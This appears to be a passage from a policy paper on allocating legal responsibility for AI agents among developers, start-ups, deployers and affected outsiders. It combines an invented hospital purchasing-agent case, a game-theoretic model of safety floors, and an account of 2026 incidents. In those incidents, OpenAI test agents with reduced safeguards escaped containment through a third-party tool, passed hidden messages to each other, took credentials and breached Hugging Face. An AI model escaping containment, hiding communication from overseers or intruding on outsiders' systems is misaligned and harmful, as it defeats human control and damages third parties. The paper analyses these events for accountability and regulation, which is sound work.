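German petrol stations provide some evidence that this can happen between competing companies. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. The study inferred which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, and the software was much simpler than today's agents. Still, a regulator that examined each station's software separately could have missed the problem, and the motorists who paid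 more had no say in whether the stations adopted it.

The companies that make agents' tools are the hardest to fit into the scheme. A purchasing agent might use a search engine, a payment service and a currency converter from three different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, although their tools are central to what an agent can do.

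Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This requirement works for a company that sells the start-up a component, but it works badly for a website that an agent finds and uses while it is running because, as Schnurr observes, the website's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Nobody has settled whether Article 25(4) covers such websites.

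A broad reading would be awkward in the hospital case. The agent uses the supplier's ordering system, which is an online service. If the agent were high-risk and the article covered every such service, the supplier would have to sign an agreement to help the start-up comply with the law, and might be in breach when the agent damaged its records.

A narrow reading would leave out companies whose tools make agents dangerous. Schnurr worries more about a broad reading, because suppliers facing vague duties might refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but his point about websites holds regardless of that interest. A reasonable compromise would cover companies that knowingly offer tools for agents but exclude websites that agents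 happen to visit.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). It also applies to frontier AI, where different companies each have part of the control and part of the knowledge.

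Sometimes the problem is only a lack of information. If the developer knew about the model's persistence, and the hospital would have withheld the password had it known too, a warning from the developer would have prevented the accident. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. This would help most with interactions between agents, which no single company can observe, and less with the hospital's case, because the AI Office would not normally hear about a single hospital's passwords.

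Better information would not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose an accident like the supplier's costs €300,000 and has a 20% chance of happening each year. The hospital could reduce the chance to 5% by having staff approve unusual orders by hand, which would cost €20,000 a year. This would reduce average accident losses by €45,000 a year, more than the staff time costs, so the hospital ought to do it.

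If the developer, the start-up and the hospital share the cost of any accident equally, spending €20,000 saves the hospital only €15,000, so it does not spend the money. This can happen even when all three know these figures exactly. If none of them has to compensate the supplier, the hospital saves nothing by spending the €20,000.

The companies could solve this by contract. The developer and the start-up would each save €15,000 if the hospital took the precaution, so they could pay the hospital to take it. Three companies might agree on such a contract, but a developer is unlikely to negotiate with thousands of deployers. The alternative is to make one party bear the whole remaining cost. A hospital that had to pay the full €300,000 would approve the orders by hand.

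Making the hospital pay for every accident would give the developer and the start-up less reason to be careful. A better arrangement would make each company pay for harm it caused by breaking its own duties, and decide in advance who pays for the rest, including accidents in which everyone complied and those in which nobody could prove what went wrong. That party could insure against these costs and would have a strong reason to insist on better information from the others.

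Residual responsibility is needed even when the parties share information, and it would encourage them to do so. The main objection is that a company might have to pay for an accident it could not have prevented. This is a real drawback, but without such a rule the supplier pays, and it had even less control. The arrangement also works only if the responsible party has enough money or insurance, which a small start-up may not have.

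Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person in each company should answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that an agent carries out. The company would record who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still stop it. This would make it harder for a company to blame a committee or the machine. But it would not settle responsibility between companies, because the hospital, the start-up and the developer could each name someone who had made a defensible decision.

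### Who did what in the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many companies, but OpenAI had far more control than the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company trained the models, ran the tests and reduced the models' safeguards for those tests. Its agents were supposed to stay off the internet.

The agents got out through Artifactory, a tool that the company JFrog made and OpenAI ran on its own systems. Toolmakers like JFrog have no main role under the AI Act. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July and resumed testing the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. JFrog could repair its software, but only OpenAI could decide whether to keep testing.

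Knowledge was also scattered within OpenAI. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled an outage in July did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This was a problem of many hands inside a single company. A considerable advantage of addressing the company as a whole is that a regulator would not need to work out which team was at fault before holding OpenAI responsible.

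Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face had reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

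On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on the company's systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the address of an OpenAI server. The companies needed each other's evidence to see that they were investigating the same attack.

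Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. For the outside check, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. That is reassuring about the published text, but six days is a short time to investigate events that stretched over months.

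Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents in which its models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment. Outside testers complicate responsibility, because the developer supplies the model while another company may set up the computers meant to contain it. OpenAI has also had incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said these were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that chooses an outside tester can still require proper isolation in the contract and check it before the test begins.

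The evidence about Australia is weaker. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's lawsuit cites incidents involving Australian government websites. The allegations remain untested. The news site Bot Mutiny lists access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in its tracker of OpenAI's agents.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Australian government websites |
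|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the models? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, according to California |
| Who hosted the tests? | OpenAI, on its research systems | A third party supplied the environment | Presumably OpenAI |
| Who was testing? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, according to California |
| Who suffered the intrusion? | Hugging Face, and a customer of the cloud company Modal | Real organisations in four incidents | Australian government bodies |
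| Who discovered it? | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic | Probably OpenAI, which California says notified dozens of affected organisations |
| Who disclosed it? | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic | It was public by October; California cited it in November |
| Which authorities have acted, and against whom? | California has sued OpenAI; the AI Office has questioned it | The AI Office has questioned Anthropic | California has included it in its suit against OpenAI |

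### Which authority can act

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists American authorities that are looking into the attack on Hugging Face: a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a group of states acting together, and Alabama, California, Florida and Montana, each with its own inquiry. The EU AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

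It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission has not found a violation.

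The official has a reasonable case. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product, and if it was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI could hardly claim it had not reached the market. But the exemption might still cover the model that did most of the damage, which was for internal use only.

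This result is odd for a statute that applies to so many kinds of actors. Adding tool makers or users to the list would not help, because the problem is which activities the law covers. California's frontier law applies to far fewer kinds of actors, but it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

California's lawsuit relies on more general law. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. The court might count differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

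### Outsiders suffered, and the developer was in charge

These incidents support both sides of the argument. Hugging Face was a victim of the attack, a witness to it and the first to disclose it. An account with only a regulator and a developer leaves Hugging Face out, so it describes the harm badly and omits a source of evidence that OpenAI needed. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by the time of California's lawsuit, although the complaint says the company told investigators of more than 80. A regulator relying on public disclosures would have missed most of them, and some affected organisations might have been able to tell it more.

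But an outsider can matter to the regulator even if it is not the right party to place duties on. The agents exploited security flaws at Hugging Face, and fixing them sooner might have limited the damage. Hugging Face could not, however, have stopped OpenAI's tests or restored the models' safeguards. No other company stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face, so a long chain of duties would have added little. A duty to notify affected organisations promptly would protect outsiders while binding only the developer.

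Calling the agents "rogue" can hide how much control the developer had. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. Nissenbaum had earlier described a similar habit of making the computer a scapegoat. People at OpenAI chose the safeguards, the test environment and when to resume testing, although nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

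Control also includes the ability to stop. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If so, better detection alone would not have been enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind when they ask for a way to stop a system that someone has already used or tested.

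The known incidents probably overrepresent accidents in developers' own tests, so they do not show that deployers hardly matter. Developers keep detailed records of their tests, and Anthropic could search its own once it knew what to look for. A hospital may have only a list of orders and a complaint from a supplier, and neither may reach a regulator or the press. The known incidents are good evidence that developers need duties covering unreleased models, but poor evidence about how often agents cause harm in hospitals, banks or schools.

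## Choosing whom a rule should bind

A rule for one company can change how careful another company is. A regulator trying to prevent accidents like the one at the hospital's supplier might first regulate the start-up that built the purchasing agent, since the start-up knows what the agent is for. If the regulator overlooks how that rule affects other companies, it could make the agent more dangerous.

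### A game between a developer and a start-up

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. One company develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular market. In the hospital case, the specialist is the start-up. The game has four steps:

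1. The regulator announces a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety, for the developer, the start-up or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, or gives up.
4. The start-up raises the safety of the product further, or gives up.

If either company gives up, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the companies choose only how much to invest in safety. If x is the safety of the developer's model, y is the safety of the finished product and k is the developer's share of the revenue, their payoffs are:

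developer's payoff = k × y − x²

start-up's payoff = (1 − k) × y − (y − x)²

Revenue rises with safety because customers pay for it. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. The start-up earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, and it stops after adding 0.25 because any further improvement would cost more than it brings in. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Without any rule, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

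Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the start-up's finished product and none for the developer. The product is already safer than that, but the rule changes the developer's incentives. The developer knows that the start-up must reach 0.4 whatever model it receives, so if the developer contributes nothing, the start-up has to supply all 0.4 itself. The developer then earns 0.2 at no cost, which is better than 0.1875. The start-up's payoff falls to 0.04, but that is still better than giving up. The finished product is 20% less safe than it would have been without the rule.

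Without the floor, the developer could not gain by doing this. A start-up that received a completely unsafe model would add 0.25, and the developer would earn only 0.125.

The table applies the same equations to several floors, always with an equal split.

| Floor | Developer's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's payoff | Start-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
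| 0.4 for the start-up | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the start-up | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the start-up | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the start-up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 for the start-up alone makes the product less safe. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its contribution. A floor above 0.5 cannot backfire, because it requires a safer product than the companies would have made without it. If the developer receives only 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game some weak floor backfires for every split that gives both companies a share.

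The danger therefore comes from weak downstream rules, and a strict one can work. A floor of 1 that binds only the start-up doubles the product's safety, but the start-up then earns nothing and in practice might well leave the market.

Floors for both companies can leave both better off. With floors of 0.5 and 1, each company contributes 0.5 and earns a third more than it would without a rule. The companies could promise each other the same contributions without a regulator, but the start-up would be tempted to break its promise. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the start-up could raise its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.31 by contributing 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would leave the developer with a payoff of 0.125. A developer that expected this would contribute less. The floors hold both companies to their promises, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

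The two-party model works fairly well for this game. According to a revised version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues, a floor for the developer alone never backfires. In the example, it raises the product's safety by half, though the developer earns less than it would without a rule.

### What the game leaves out

The model shows that a rule can backfire under certain assumptions, some of which fit the hospital case badly. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or determine whether lawmakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

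In the game, customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and a floor could not make matters worse. The hospital would pay for an agent that doesn't waste its money, but perhaps not for one that protects its supplier's computers. Weak rules may therefore be less likely to backfire when outsiders suffer the harm, because the market already gives outsiders little protection.

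Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the start-up in the game can only add safety, whereas a real downstream developer may weaken a model's safeguards by accident. They also treat safety from either company as interchangeable. If a model works around obstacles, a start-up can partly compensate by adding an approval step, but it cannot retrain the model.

The two-party model also looks better because the start-up is assumed to add the same 0.25 however safe the developer's model already is. If customers cared less about each further improvement, the start-up would probably add less to a safer model, and a rule for the developer alone would achieve less than the table suggests.

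The game also has no supplier. The floors of 0.5 and 1 maximize the two companies' combined earnings, so a regulator that counted the supplier's losses would have reason to set them higher. With an equal split, it could raise the floors to 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the finished product before either company earned less than it would with no rule.

Despite these limits, the basic concern is plausible. Laufer compares a downstream rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then check their own produce less carefully. Researchers could look for the same behaviour among AI developers by comparing how much safety work they do for customers in regulated and unregulated fields. The results would be relevant to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would prevent states from adding several kinds of duty for developers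 but let them regulate deployers. If the federal duties were weak, modest state rules for deployers might give developers a reason to do less safety work.

### Criteria for choosing an addressee

The game has only two companies and assumes the regulator can bind either. A regulator facing a longer chain needs a way to choose whom to bind. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four criteria.

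The more a company controls how an AI system is designed or operates, the more responsibility it should have. The developer controls the training of the hospital's purchasing agent, the start-up controls its tools, and the hospital controls its budget and login.

Duties should go to those who can reasonably foresee a harm and prevent it. The developer can foresee that its model may look for ways around obstacles, and the start-up can foresee that suppliers will sometimes reject orders.

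**Benefit.** Those who profit from AI should bear some of the cost of making it safe. Teichmann warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that someone else had certified it. This is the opposite of the problem in the game.

**Capability.** A duty is useful only if the company it binds has the expertise, money and technical access to perform it. A hospital that uses a model through an API can monitor its orders but cannot examine how the model works.

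Curl and Rozenshtein add that courts need an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, and that regulators must be able to see whether a company is complying, which is easier when there are few companies to monitor. They also note that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which is another reason to prefer a group small enough to inspect.

### When the criteria conflict

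The company with the most control may lack the information to use it well. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East. Similarly, a rule requiring the developer in the hospital case to block unsafe purchasing agents could lead it to block all purchasing agents if it couldn't tell which were unsafe.

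Developers are easier to oversee because there are fewer of them, but it is easier to write a precise duty for the start-up. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow, because the models' many uses have little in common except technical properties such as size. They add that such models are hard to evaluate because they have no single task to test. When a system has one task, testers know what it should do and which inputs it will receive, and other testers can repeat the result. The purchasing agent has one task, so a regulator could require it to stop after a supplier rejects an order and check that it does. In the game, a floor for the developer is the safest choice, but in practice the regulator may struggle to define it.

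The control criterion also leads to a questionable result for open-weight models. Teichmann says that the AI Act relaxes some duties on developers that publish their weights because they no longer control how others use the models. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model has full control over it until release. If duties depended only on control after release, a developer could avoid responsibility by giving up control. It would make more sense to judge control at the time of each decision, including the decision to publish.

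When a company is small, limiting its duties to what it can do conflicts with protecting others it might harm. Teichmann suggests that a small company fine-tuning an open model might only have to document the model's limits and test its own narrow use. That is reasonable for faults in the original model that the small company cannot repair. But if an AI agent disables a supplier's ordering system, the supplier loses just as much whether the agent belongs to a ten-person start-up or a large company.

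Finally, the company with the most control may be abroad. If the developer has no staff or property in the regulator's country, a duty on the hospital may be the only one a court can enforce, even though the hospital knows least about the model.

The criteria have no common unit, so adding them up won't settle these conflicts. Curl and Rozenshtein list another factor that does provide one. It gives responsibility to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This works well when one precaution is enough, but in the hospital case at least two are worth taking.

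### The hospital case under the two-party model

A regulator using the two-party model binds only the developer. Before releasing a model, the developer must test how it behaves when another company's system refuses a request. If the model tends to force its way past refusals, the developer must reduce that tendency, warn its customers and report any serious accidents it learns about. These duties go beyond California's frontier law, because a two-day disruption at a supplier falls well short of that law's definition of catastrophic risk.

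One improvement by the developer helps every hospital. In the earlier example, an accident cost €300,000 and had a 20% chance of happening each year. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use similar agents, and that the developer can reduce the chance to 15% by spending €2 million a year on training and testing. Each hospital's expected losses fall by €15,000, or €15 million in total. (These are losses from accidents that the hospitals' agents cause, whoever ends up paying for them.)

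The regulator still learns little about what happens after release, because the developer may never hear about the accident. It also cannot make the hospital's staff approve unusual orders, a precaution that cost €20,000 a year in the earlier example and prevented three quarters of accidents.

That precaution is still worth taking after the developer has improved the model. It would reduce the chance of an accident from 15% to 3.75%, which saves €33,750 per hospital. Subtracting the cost of the staff leaves a gain of €13,750 per hospital, or €13.75 million for all 1,000. A regulator that dealt only with the developer would have no direct way to obtain this gain.

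### The hospital case under the multi-actor model

A multi-actor regulator asks what each party could contribute. The developer keeps its earlier duties and must also give the start-up enough information to test its agent. The start-up must test the agent in its purchasing role, keep logs, and make the agent stop and ask a person when a supplier rejects an order. The hospital must give the agent a limited login and have staff approve unusual orders. The cloud host cannot see what the agent is doing, so it only has to keep records of computing use and disconnect an account when officials lawfully order it to. The supplier has no duties but gains the right to hear about the accident promptly and to get the relevant logs.

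| Actor | Duty under the two-party model | Duty under the multi-actor model | Information it has | Policing role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test for forcing through refused requests, reduce it, warn customers and report accidents | The same, and help the start-up test its agent | Test results and the start-up's traffic | Can suspend the start-up's access |
| Cloud host | None | Keep records and obey lawful orders to disconnect | Computing use | Can cut off the start-up, but not one agent |
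| Start-up | None | Make the agent stop when refused, test it and keep logs | The agent's instructions, tools and actions | Can disconnect the hospital |
| Hospital | None | Limit the login and approve unusual orders | The agent's permissions and orders | Can switch off the agent |
| Supplier | None | None, but it has rights to a warning and the logs | Strange requests and its own losses | Can block the hospital's account and complain to the regulator |

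The regulator can now learn about the accident from four companies besides the developer, and any of them might notice something the others missed. But the companies' duties depend on one another. Whenever the developer changes its model, the start-up has to test its agent again, and it may have to send the hospital new instructions. If the developer updates the model every month, and 500 start-ups each spend two days testing their agents after each update, the testing takes 12,000 working days a year. Some of that testing would be worthwhile without any law. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that agreeing on shared safety standards gets harder as the number of parties grows.

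These costs can exceed the benefit of a legal duty even when the precaution itself is worth taking. Suppose a statutory duty costs each hospital €15,000 a year in legal advice, reports and inspections. That is more than the €13,750 gain from having staff approve unusual orders, so the duty would do more harm than good. If a contract could secure the same precaution at an extra cost of €3,000 per hospital, each hospital would still gain €10,750.

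The figures are invented, but contracts may well be cheaper here. The start-up already has a contract with every hospital it serves and can build the approval step into its software once for all of them.

### One legal duty, several contracts

A regulator can therefore accept the multi-actor description of the hospital case in full and still bind only one company. The law could require the developer to include certain clauses in its contracts when it supplies a model for agents that act on other companies' systems. The start-up would have to promise that its agent will stop after a refusal, and that it will report accidents to the developer and put matching clauses in its own contracts. The hospital would promise to limit the login and approve unusual orders. If the hospital broke its promise, the start-up could disconnect it, and if the start-up did nothing, the developer could suspend the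 start-up.

Only the developer would answer to the regulator, but the hospital's behaviour would depend on how carefully the developer and the start-up each policed their own customers. As with the audits in Illinois, the two-party model would be more accurate about whom the law binds than about how it is enforced.

Teichmann wants the EU's AI Office to publish recommended clauses for contracts between model providers and the companies that use their models. EU data protection law already has such standard clauses. The AI clauses would require providers to supply documentation, warn customers of newly discovered risks and help fix faults, and would require customers to follow the instructions for use. Providers of models with systemic risk would also keep track of important deployments so that they could quickly warn the companies running them, much as a manufacturer does in a product recall.

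Contracts could also supply the commitment missing from the game. In the game, the companies agree only on how to split revenue, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that their result may only show that this is a poor kind of contract. Enforcing the start-up's promise alone would not be enough, because the developer would then cut its contribution to 0.29. If a court could instead hold the developer to a contribution of 0.5 and the start-up to a safety level of 1, both companies would earn the higher payoff without a regulator. But they would have no reason to go beyond that level to protect the supplier, so the law would still have to set the minimum.

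This arrangement can fail in several ways. The start-up is the developer's customer, so the developer may overlook its violations, as an auditor might overlook a client's. To prevent this, the regulator would have to inspect a sample of the developer's contracts and fine the developer for ignoring breaches. The developer could also add clauses that mainly benefit itself, such as one that makes the start-up pay for every accident, including those the model caused. Published standard clauses would make such terms easier to spot, and the law could forbid the worst of them.

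The supplier has no contract about the agent. Its simplest claim is probably against the hospital, the only one of these companies it has a contract with, provided that contract covers damage caused by the hospital's software. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the start-up, and the start-up from the developer. If nobody could prove what went wrong, the hospital would be left responsible. A hospital is more likely than a small start-up to have insurance, so this result may be less harsh than it seems.

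In the hospital case, it is probably best to bind the developer and the start-up directly and the hospital by contract. Only the developer can change the model, and there are few developers to supervise. The start-up needs a duty of its own because the developer may be too lenient with a customer, and the regulator can test a purchasing agent more easily than a general-purpose model. That duty should be narrow, since thousands of companies may have to comply with it, but also demanding. A test that almost every agent already passed would do little to protect the supplier and, if the game-theoretic model is right, might encourage the developer to do less.

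The answer changes if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer then cannot suspend the start-up's access and may not know that the start-up exists. The regulator can still control what developers publish, but it has to deal with the start-up directly about the agent.

If the developer is beyond the regulator's reach, the regulator can instead bind the start-up or the hospital and rely on them to demand safety from the developer. Teichmann describes a similar pattern in the United States, where employers and banks that face liability for their use of AI ask vendors for bias audits, documentation and promises to cover their losses. How well this works depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals could refuse any agent whose developer won't disclose its tests, but a single hospital would probably have to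 accept the developer's standard terms.
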